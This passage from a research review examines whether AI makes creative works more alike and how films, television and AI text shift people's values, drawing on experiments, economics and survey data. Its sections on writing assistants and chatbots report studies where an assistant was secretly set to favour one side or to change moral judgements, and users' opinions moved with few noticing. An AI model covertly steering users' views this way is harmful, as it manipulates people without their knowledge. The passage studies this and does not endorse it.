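| Weaver | 3.3 | 13.6 |

The columns can add up to more than 100 per cent because some responses contained several metaphors. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the same metaphor appearing in nine out of ten responses is arguably more uniform than two clusters would have been. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind argument, because it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

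Neither group knows whether people would give more varied answers, since people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but did not use them because they suspected that most were AI-written. Studies of how AI changes human writing will face this problem more often as AI use spreads.

Changing the prompt makes responses somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues prompted for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

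### Wording and ideas

Texts can share wording without sharing ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated the two by studying computer code, where the same method can appear under different variable names. He analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026.

Many of these programs need an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make their random steps repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 92 per cent in May 2026.

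Burtch then compared whole programs within each contest. He measured their distance in wording by the code fragments they shared, and their distance in ideas with a model that places programs close together when they take a similar approach. After ChatGPT's release, the average distance in wording shrank by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, which adds up to about 9 per cent of the starting distance by May 2026. He found no statistically significant change in the distance in ideas.

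This does not show that ideas stayed equally varied. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the monthly change in the variety of ideas runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so it includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Contests with more AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches, though the link was about half as strong as for wording.

Despite the null result, variable names and data-loading routines converged, while the choice of machine-learning method did not. Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and let the model fill in the rest with common defaults. If novelists work the same way, a writer who asks for a specific plot may still get the same character names and weather as other writers, and one who asks only for a romance may get the same plot too. Fiction could converge more than contest code, because contestants have a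 strong incentive to find a method that beats the others.

Sourati and colleagues report that when people had language models polish Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to infer the writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them.

The convergence can favour one culture's style. In a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and others, AI writing suggestions pulled users towards Western styles. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* describes this as a shift from culturally distinctive expression towards styles the model represents more strongly. If most writers already used those styles, the average distance between all texts might barely change, even though the minority's texts lost much of what set them apart.

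Varied wording can also hide a repeated plot, much as Rios-Sialer warned. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes GPT-4's continuations of a Kafka story. The continuations would count as new by one standard of novelty, even though human readers find them conventional and alike.

### Where people enter the process

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* compares ways of dividing the work on a story between people and AI. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage and saw only the prompt and the previous stage's output. 333 people contributed to 427 story versions. Other people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured how much stories from the same prompt differed.

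Stories made entirely by AI scored higher for creativity than stories made entirely by people (5.10 against 4.35) but lower for diversity (0.19 against 0.53). Two separate AI chains produced the same plot, in which a researcher who has lost his daughter treats a conscious AI as compensation. In a second study, people took one role and AI did the rest.

| People's only role | Diversity of the final stories |
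|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

Human reviewers made little difference to diversity, because they could only comment and the AI decided what to change. Human revisers often dropped or replaced parts of the story, while AI mostly reworded or elaborated what was there. Having people do the planning looks like the best compromise, since those stories scored close to the all-AI ones on creativity. However, the differences in creativity between the four roles weren't statistically significant, and each role had fewer than 30 chains.

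Some of the human diversity came from writers ignoring the assignment. One person's draft was off topic, describing a young man asleep on a bench, and its creativity rating rose two points after the next person turned him into an AI waking up. A high diversity score can therefore partly reflect writing that readers like less. The study also used an old model at a temperature of 0.5, so the exact gap may not apply to current models.

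*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven arrangements on 2,200 short stories and 2,200 explanations for odd events. One task asked why stars might be disappearing from the sky. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a cloud was passing, or that aliens were draining the stars' energy. Three AI answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

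When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the explanations were more varied than those people wrote alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text. This seems to conflict with the chain experiment, where human planning preserved more variety than human writing, but there AI revised the human drafts twice afterwards. Before those revisions, stories that people had planned and stories that people had drafted were about equally diverse. Both experiments suggest that the most variety remains when a person produces the final version.

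Variety also increased in most arrangements when the assistant used five different models and a range of personas. Peter and colleagues likewise found that specialised models helped keep proposed solutions to climate change more varied.

### Why a small loss can become a large one

The effect of AI on a whole population depends on how many people use it. Nguyen and colleagues express this as

$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_H+x^2D_A+2x(1-x)D_{HA}$$

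where $x$ is the share of people using AI. $D_H$ is the average distance between two works made without AI, $D_A$ the distance between two made with it, and $D_{HA}$ the distance between one of each.

If $D_H$ and $D_{HA}$ are both 0.5 and $D_A$ is 0.2, diversity falls by 15 per cent when half the population uses AI and by 60 per cent when everyone does. The fall is smaller at half adoption because only a quarter of all pairs then consist of two AI works. Partial adoption can increase diversity if AI works are very unlike human ones. If $D_{HA}$ is 0.7 and the other values are unchanged, diversity is 5 per cent higher at half adoption than with no AI, but still 60 per cent lower at full adoption.

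In a separate test with GPT-5.4, participants could accept or decline AI help in explaining odd events, with 50 participants for each kind of help. The results below include those who declined, and a value of 1 means the same as people working without AI.

| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
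| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The kind of help that preserved variety did the least for quality and saved the least time. Someone who wants a good answer quickly would choose a finished answer, which is the same dilemma Doshi and Hauser described. But more people accepted ideas than finished answers, so speed may not be all they want, although the groups are too small to be sure of that difference.

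### What happened on an art platform

In experiments, people do the same task, while artists online choose their own subjects. Zhou and Lee (2024) studied artists who adopted image generators and found that their most novel works became more novel while their average work became less novel. Viewers' favourites also became less concentrated among a few artists.

In a follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) examined 31,076 artists on one platform between August 2021 and December 2023, comparing those who used AI with similar artists who didn't. They plotted the subject of each artwork as a point on a map of ideas, then drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around pins. Works at the corners of the boundary counted as novel.

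The AI users' boundary grew faster after October 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out. At first a small group made most of the novel works. The top tenth of AI users made about 35 per cent of them before image generators arrived and a larger share soon afterwards, but only about 23 per cent by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth made more than 30 per cent throughout.

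Most of the gain came from making more pictures. An artist who used to make 20 pictures a month, two of them novel, might now make 60, three of them novel. The number of novel pictures would rise by half, but their share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that AI helped artists come up with new ideas other than by increasing their output.

The range of subjects widened and more people contributed to it, which is evidence against a simple narrowing. But the boundary of that range depends only on the most unusual works, so the works inside it could become more alike without changing it. The measure also compares subjects and not styles, so a castle and a spaceship in the same glossy style would count as very different. The average picture became less novel, and viewers who browse at random would mostly see pictures like it.

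### When models work on each other's output

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied what happens when nobody chooses or edits. Their loop works like the game of telephone:

1. An image generator turns a written prompt into a picture.
2. A second model describes the picture in words.
3. The generator makes a new picture from the description alone.
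4. The two models repeat this for 100 rounds.

Hintze and colleagues chose 100 very different starting prompts and ran each at seven temperature settings, for 700 runs in all. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the final descriptions fell into about twelve groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music".

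The pictures probably converge partly because each description leaves out most of the picture, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually appears in such scenes. Once a description omits the peace deal, later rounds cannot recover it. Hintze attributes much of the convergence to what people tend to photograph, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched abruptly to another generic motif.

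The drift is well supported, since it also appeared with all 16 combinations of four image generators and four models that describe images. The count of twelve is rougher, because the clustering method behind it gave between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analysed each temperature separately, and some groups are as broad as "sports and action imagery". People don't usually make pictures this way, so the result applies best to automated systems that produce and revise work without anyone looking at it.

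Work can also lose variety when only people pass it along. In Bartlett's experiments, people retold stories from memory in a chain, and the stories drifted towards what the tellers expected. The all-human chains in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* also lost some diversity between the first draft and the last revision.

Groups that mix people and AI may produce more varied work than groups of either alone. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through repeated rounds in networks of people, of AI, or of both. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories, and would have ranked first in a test of only the first few rounds, but they lost variety over time. The mixed networks began at about the same level as the human-only ones, gained the most variety and finished with the most varied stories.

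### Training on earlier models' output

The models in Hintze's loop never changed, whereas model collapse is the loss of rare patterns when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. It can happen by chance alone. Imagine that each new model learns the mix of styles in 100 songs and then generates 100 songs to train the next. A style found in only one of the first 100 songs has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next set, and once it is gone, no later model can learn it. On average, the chance that two randomly picked songs differ in style falls by 1 per cent with each new model, so after 50 models it is about 61 per cent of its original value.

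Adding new human work largely solves this version of the problem. If 10 of the 100 songs in each set are new ones by people whose styles are as varied as before, diversity settles at about 95 per cent of its original level, and lost styles can return. Real training sets are also much larger than 100 songs, so styles disappear by chance far more slowly.

Adding human work to the training data helps much less if developers also favour likely outputs. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the river metaphor's share from 60 to 81 per cent. If the next model trained on that output and used the same temperature, the share would be 97 per cent. If human metaphors replaced a tenth of each training set, the share would still reach 96 per cent, and it would pass 99 per cent with the model after that. The other metaphors would remain in the training data, but users would almost never see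 them. Developers would need to change their sampling as well as their training data.

If people publish only the AI outputs that surprise them, the next training set may be more varied than what the model produced, but it will be less varied if they publish whatever resembles last year's hits. Even careful selection can't recover a pattern that the model no longer produces, so new human work still matters.

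### Can less variety produce more novelty?

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that narrowing within fields can lead to new combinations across them, because AI puts specialised ideas into a common form that is easier to carry from one field to another. A screenwriter might take the structure of a Western, add characters from a science fiction epic and have AI blend the dialogue. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first, and that a wave of new combinations will follow only if people treat AI's output as raw material rather than simply accepting it.

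AI could narrow each genre and still increase the number of combinations readers see. Suppose two genres have ten plot devices each, which makes 100 possible pairs, but writers try only ten because few know both genres. If AI cut each genre to six devices, only 36 pairs would remain. But if it also made mixing so easy that writers tried half of those, readers would see 18 combinations instead of ten. The other 64 pairs would no longer be available to anyone.

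Ghafouri offers a framework and examples, not data. The art platform provides some support, since its range of subjects grew while the average picture became less novel. But Zhou and colleagues traced that growth to artists making more pictures, which can happen without ideas spreading between fields. A better test would track how often per picture AI users combine subjects that artists had rarely put together before. The argument also depends on the fields staying different. If AI gives Westerns and science fiction the same plots and characters, a hybrid of the two won't offer much that is new.

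### Which kinds of similarity are established

A single model's answers to a single prompt vary less than people's. Studies that compared the two directly found this for essays, stories and explanations of odd events, so the finding doesn't depend on the disputed baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*. Different models' answers also resemble one another, but nobody yet knows how much more than different people's answers do.

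There is good evidence that works people make with AI are more alike in wording and routine detail. Their ideas are also often more alike when AI supplies the idea or the finished text, but people can avoid this by writing the final version themselves, in which case their ideas can be about as varied as those of people working alone.

It is still uncertain whether published works as a whole have become more alike. Most of the experiments give everyone the same task, which removes the variety that comes from authors choosing their own subjects. The evidence from real markets is mixed. The range of subjects on the art platform widened, but in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of novels, the best-selling AI-heavy books shared slightly more rare phrases with earlier books than bestsellers written by humans did. Comparing the plots of human and AI-heavy novels published in the same genre and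 year would be more informative than another experiment with a shared prompt.

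## How films, television and AI text change what people value

Similar works can narrow people's values only if they change their audience. Television has influenced decisions as serious as how many children to have. Writing assistants and chatbots can also shift people's opinions, though usually only slightly. Nobody has measured how years of AI-made entertainment would affect people.

### Four routes from a work to its audience

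People may come to like something just because they encounter it often, as when a song grows on them. They may learn how others live, for example that women in cities run businesses. They may imitate a character they admire. Or they may change their beliefs about what other people approve of, and then adjust what they say and do.

Seeing more of a way of life can make it more or less attractive. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, review two studies of television and migration with opposite results. Braga (2007) found that Albanians who lived closer to Italian transmitters were more likely to emigrate, while Farré and Fasani (2013) found that television made Indonesians less likely to move within their country. Television may have lowered Indonesians' overly high expectations of moving. In the United States, the reality show *16 and Pregnant* showed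 the difficulties of teenage mothers, and Kearney and Levine (2014) estimated that it cut teenage births by 5.7 per cent in the 18 months after it began.

The effect of a work also depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. DellaVigna and La Ferrara model a person who spends a share $s_i$ of their time on activity $i$. Each activity pushes some outcome, such as how many children the person has, up or down by an amount $\beta_i$. When activity $i$ becomes more appealing, the outcome changes at the rate

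$$s_i(\beta_i-\bar{\beta})$$

where $\bar{\beta}$ is the average effect of everything the person does, weighted by time. This explains a surprising finding about violent films, which seem to reduce violent crime in the short run. Some of the audience would otherwise have been getting drunk in bars. By the same reasoning, if AI-made dramas replaced human-made ones with similar characters and morals, people's values needn't change however long they watched.

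If people keep watching a familiar series while its content changes, they don't give up any other activity. The rate is then $s_i$ for each unit of change in $\beta_i$, so a popular series whose moral content slowly changed could have a large effect.

### Soap operas and births in Brazil

For decades, one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or novelas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used the gradual spread of the network's signal to estimate how the novelas affected family size.

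In an earlier version of the paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) analysed 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. Real Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and about three in 1991. The novelas' families were small partly because each story followed four or five of them, and larger families would have needed too many characters. The novelas didn't address family planning explicitly, and the government had no policy of reducing births.

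Globo reached 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. The economists compared how births changed in areas that had just gained the signal with how they changed over the same years in areas that hadn't. This removes the effect of permanent differences between areas and of nationwide trends. The comparison would still mislead if Globo had tended to arrive just as births were about to fall for other reasons. But births didn't start falling until after the signal came, and governments had handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours.

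DellaVigna and La Ferrara summarise published estimates that Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling was associated with a similar reduction. If the effect lasted 20 years, it would mean about one fewer birth for every ten women. The estimate includes women who had no television, so the effect on regular viewers was probably larger. Globo's expansion accounts for about 7 per cent of the fall in the chance of giving birth between 1980 and 1991.

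The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, who had fewer other sources of information about different ways of living. The 2008 version found no clear effect on women under 25, but an 11 per cent reduction among women aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

### Was it the stories?

La Ferrara and colleagues found evidence that television's stories helped lower births, though television could also have done so without anyone imitating a character, for instance by keeping couples up late. The effect was larger for women within four years of a leading character's age, and in years after a novela in which the heroine rose in society.

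Parents also copied names from the novelas. The economists listed the 20 most common names among children born around 1994 in each of 366 areas. The list included the name of a main character from that year's novelas in 33 per cent of areas with the signal, against 8.5 per cent of areas without it. Only 47 areas lacked the signal, so the second figure represents four areas, but the gap stayed about the same after adjusting for differences such as wealth and education. The names show that the novelas influenced viewers, though liking a name is a taste rather than a value.

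The arrival of a rival network, SBT, had no significant effect on births, even in areas Globo hadn't reached. SBT relied heavily on shows from Mexico and the United States, which Brazilians generally didn't see as realistic portraits of their own society. Globo set its novelas in places viewers recognised, and its characters celebrated national holidays on the same day as the audience. The contrast suggests people imitate characters whose lives resemble their own. But SBT's much smaller audience weakens this evidence, because it would have made any effect harder to detect.

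If foreign stories do influence people less than local ones, there is less reason to share Rettberg's fear that American stories will displace Norwegian ones. But AI weakens this protection, because it can easily move an American plot to a Norwegian town and give the characters Norwegian names.

### Cable television in Indian villages

The Brazilian census recorded births but not opinions. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) uses data on both attitudes and behaviour from a survey of women in 180 communities across four Indian states and Delhi, conducted in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Cable had already reached 65 of these communities, another 21 gained it during the survey, and 94 never had it. In places that gained cable, the share of people who watched television at least weekly rose from 40 or 50 per cent to 80 or 90 per cent.

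The interviewers asked each woman whether a husband was justified in beating his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglected the children or cooked badly. More than 60 per cent of women said it was justified in at least one. Among women who wanted another child, 55 per cent hoped for a boy and about 13 per cent for a girl. Other questions covered autonomy, such as whether a woman needed permission to go to the market.

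Jensen and Oster compared the change in each woman's answers after cable arrived with changes over the same period in communities where it did not arrive. Simply comparing places with and without cable would have given the wrong answer, because women in places with cable accepted wife-beating in more situations. Cable was common in Tamil Nadu, where the average woman accepted wife-beating in 3.0 of the six situations, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 elsewhere.

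After cable arrived, women considered wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations, were less likely to prefer sons and reported more autonomy. More girls went to school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they spaced them further apart. Between 45 and 70 per cent of the difference between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years. The changes were about as large as the differences associated with five more years of schooling. The average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned.

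Before cable arrived, the villages that got it were not changing faster than the others, which makes it more likely that cable caused the later changes. But the evidence comes from only 21 communities, and something else that arrived with cable could have been the cause.

The women may also have learned from television what an interviewer would want to hear. Jensen and Oster consider this possibility and point to the changes in school enrolment and births, which are harder to misreport. They add that a change in what women think is the correct answer would be a step towards changing behaviour. This would be an example of the fourth route, in which people learn what others approve of before they come to agree.

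### More choice in the village, less difference between places

Popular Indian serials showed city women who worked, controlled money and had few children. Village women who had known one way of running a household now knew of another, so cable widened their options, but it also made villages more like cities. Cowen saw the same pattern in trade, but here it concerns values as well as tastes.

The Indian study is therefore direct evidence for the fifth link in the argument, that exposure changes what people think is right. It is also direct evidence that exposure can narrow differences between communities, though few people would regret that in this case. Views within a village may have become more varied for a time, if some women changed their minds before their neighbours did, but average attitudes can't show this.

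Cable had the largest effects where attitudes to women had been worst, and so where its programmes differed most from local life. AI-made drama may have much less effect on people who have watched similar human-made drama for years. It could have a larger effect where there is little fiction in the local language and AI suddenly produces a lot of it.

Entertainment can reach people who would never look for its message. Novelas attracted nearly everyone, while DellaVigna and La Ferrara note that documentaries mostly attract people who already agree with their message. Jacobsen (2011) found that purchases of carbon offsets rose by about 50 per cent near cinemas that showed Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, but the effect disappeared within months.

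A programme can also have lasting effects that its makers did not intend. Bjorvatn and colleagues (2015) encouraged students at 21 randomly chosen Tanzanian schools to watch a series about young entrepreneurs, and assigned students at 22 others an ordinary film. Two years later, the first group were about 9 percentage points more likely to have started a business, but less likely to have passed their final exams.

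### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In many experiments on AI's influence, people read its arguments or talk with a chatbot. In others, they write with its help, which makes them authors as well as an audience. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is either good or bad.

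People who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured or criticised social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. Their answers in a survey afterwards also leaned further towards the assistant's view. Among people who wrote alone, 35 per cent said social media was good for society, against 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant. Opinion shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A shift of 0.22 would take someone from the middle of the range of opinion to a view more favourable than that of about 59 per cent of people.

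Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose view the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it opposed. However, the researchers surveyed participants soon after the writing, and had chosen a topic on which they expected few people to have fixed views.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardised tests in education moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In the second, the researchers recorded people's views weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People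 who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not.

New information can't fully explain the shift, because reading the same arguments in a list had less effect than writing with the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they believe from what they find themselves writing. This would be a fifth route, which watching television doesn't offer. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related change, in which writers with an AI assistant judge and develop the ideas it offers instead of searching their memories. That might explain why opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people in Williams-Ceci's first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words.

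### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither made a difference. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. In that experiment, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. Some participants had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and a stronger version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

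One explanation is that people discount a source they associate with political opponents but mostly ignore a general warning about bias. Another is that they can resist a chatbot's argument more easily than a suggestion that appears inside their own sentence. Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by giving the partisan warning to people who write with an assistant. Neither kind of warning would help much with fiction, because viewers may not think of the story as an argument.

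### Moral judgements after two weeks

Values should be harder to change than opinions about social media. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot meant to change people's moral judgements with a neutral one. The study measured how far each person's ratings moved in the intended direction, with zero meaning no movement.

| Chatbot | Average score straight afterwards | Average score two weeks later |
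|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| Neutral | −0.020 | 0.030 |

The gap between the two chatbots was still there after two weeks, longer than most of these experiments last. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers. A larger study could easily find that the effect fades.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also followed people over several weeks. In its experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two models, one that reasoned from consequences and one that reasoned from duties and rules. The researchers tested participants a week before the discussions and two weeks after them. The paper concludes that such models can change people's moral leanings. However, every participant talked to a model, so the experiment can compare the two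 models' influence but can't show how people's judgements would have changed without one.

A judgement about a dilemma isn't quite a value in Schwartz's sense, since a value has to apply across many situations. Someone might change their mind about diverting a runaway trolley and still treat their colleagues as before. Liking a text also doesn't show that it has persuaded anyone. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people can form a higher opinion of a message without changing their attitudes. Popular AI fiction could likewise please its readers without changing their values.

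### What other people seem to think

AI could also affect values by changing what people believe about one another. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. A separate group of 11,091 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted, judged the writers. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent and socially privileged when they had AI help. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

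If many people write this way, readers may conclude that their fellow citizens hold firmer views than they actually do. Some readers could then conform and others could take the opposite side, so it isn't clear whether opinion would narrow. The experiment measured how people perceived the writers, but didn't measure whether readers' own values changed.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" far more than people did. If these words became more common in unscripted speech, people must have adopted them, because nobody can paste a chatbot's text into speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in speech, but didn't firmly attribute it to AI, because the models may have favoured words that were already becoming popular.

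*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) estimates how each word's use would have changed without ChatGPT. A later version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The estimate for each word is based on the use of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44 per cent above the estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

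Use of "delve" then fell to 15 per cent below the estimate. Speakers may have started avoiding it once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer models also use it less. Other words, including "boast" and "showcase", stayed more common. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer, so there is no sign here that people's vocabulary shrank.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When they had to choose between the two words, they preferred the chatbot's in 63 per cent of cases. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary.

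Of the AI experiments, this comes closest to showing that familiarity increases liking. But choosing "mug" over "cup" requires no sacrifice and expresses no principle, so people may adopt a chatbot's words far more readily than its morals. People also copy the words of human partners to a similar degree, but millions of people talk to the same few chatbots, whose habits can then pass into the text used to train later models.

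### Whether small shifts add up

Nobody has followed audiences of AI-made films, series or novels for years, as La Ferrara and colleagues did with novelas. A similar study would be possible if a streaming service introduced AI-made drama in some regions before others and chose those regions for reasons unrelated to residents' values.

Without such studies, estimates of the long-term effect depend heavily on how quickly shifts in opinion are assumed to fade. Suppose a weekly session with a slanted assistant moves someone's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations. If half of the accumulated shift survives until the next session, the total levels off at 0.4. If 90 per cent survives, it levels off at 2.0, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to near its edge. Real shifts would probably shrink as a person approached the assistant's view, and other influences would counteract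 them. A few experiments with repeated sessions and a follow-up after six months would narrow these estimates considerably.

Even a large and lasting shift wouldn't necessarily make people more alike. Suppose two people are at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and a model's output favours 8. If both move up by one point, they end at 3 and 9, as far apart as before. If each instead moves a quarter of the way towards 8, they end at 3.5 and 8, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5. The Indian villages followed the second pattern, since those furthest from urban attitudes changed most. But in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the assistant, which could strengthen existing views as well as promote a common one. To find out which happens with AI, researchers would need to report changes in the spread of opinion as well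 as the average.

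## What keeps values diverse despite shared media

National values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, even as television, film and the internet reached most of the world. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that shared media simply make people's values alike. It comes from the World Values Survey, in which adults in different countries answer many of the same questions. The survey has covered 76 national cultures more than once, with 406,185 people in all.

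### Countries apart, neighbours together

Forty of the survey's questions about values, on matters such as divorce, religion and what children should learn, appeared in all seven rounds. One measure of divergence is the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people naming obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

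Countries can also diverge while changing in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened from 0.20 to 0.30. If Hong Kong is following the same path more slowly, the gap could still close.

Neighbouring countries became more alike in their values. After adjusting for wealth, religion and political rights, the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength. Someone who travels only within their own region may therefore meet less variety in values than before, although variety has grown across the world as a whole.

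National averages don't show how much people within a country disagree. Suppose half the people in each of two countries accept divorce. If everyone in one country came to accept it and everyone in the other came to reject it, the averages would be as far apart as possible, but nobody would disagree with a compatriot. In the actual surveys, disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others.

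Most of the divergence also came early. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and 2000s but showed no clear further change in the 2010s. The surveys end before generative AI spread, and they can't show what would have happened without shared media. Television moved attitudes in Indian villages closer to those in cities. Shared media may have had a similar effect worldwide while something stronger, perhaps rising wealth in the West, pushed countries apart.

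### Groups within one country

*Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) measured cultural distance between American groups by how accurately a computer could predict which group a person belonged to. For example, it predicted whether someone was rich or poor from the magazines, television shows and films they had chosen. If it was right only half the time, the groups had no detectable difference. The paper applied the same method to shopping, time use, social attitudes and the names people gave their babies, using datasets that started at different times between 1960 and the 1990s and ran into the 2010s.

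Most cultural differences between groups barely changed. But liberals and conservatives grew further apart in their social attitudes, as did rich and poor to a lesser extent. White and non-white Americans also diverged in what they bought. Men and women became more similar in how they spent their time between 1965 and 1995.

Bertrand and Kamenica explain why more choice need not make groups' tastes diverge. If there were only two television shows, each might cater to one group, but when there are thousands, people may choose according to personal quirks that have little to do with income or race.

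Their measure does not account for how similar the choices are. If one group drank Sprite and another drank 7 Up, the computer could tell them apart as easily as it could tell Sprite drinkers from vodka drinkers. It could likewise separate liberals from conservatives by the titles of the dramas they watched, even if one AI model had written all of them with nearly the same plots.

### Local music on global services

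Spotify subscribers pay nothing extra to hear a foreign song, so one might expect streaming to wear away local taste. Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer (2020), in *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming*, found the opposite in more than three trillion streams from 2014 to 2019. They used a gravity model, which economists use to predict trade between countries $i$ and $j$ from the sizes of their economies, $M_i$ and $M_j$, and the distance between them:

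$$\text{trade}_{ij}=G\,\frac{M_iM_j}{\text{distance}_{ij}}$$

Here $G$ is a constant. The researchers added a term for a shared official language and another for home bias, which is people's tendency to listen more to artists from their own country. Converted from logarithms, their estimates imply that listeners streamed about 14 times as much domestic music as music from an otherwise comparable foreign country in 2014, and about 19 times as much by late 2019. Sharing a language multiplied the music two countries streamed from each other by about five in 2014 and by between six and seven in late 2019.

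Earlier research on downloads had found that home bias, the preference for music from one's own country, was falling. Researchers at Spotify found it rising in every age group and among people who joined in different years, so the arrival of new kinds of user doesn't fully explain the rise. They couldn't rule out changes in the music itself, and changes in Spotify's catalogue or recommendations may also have contributed.

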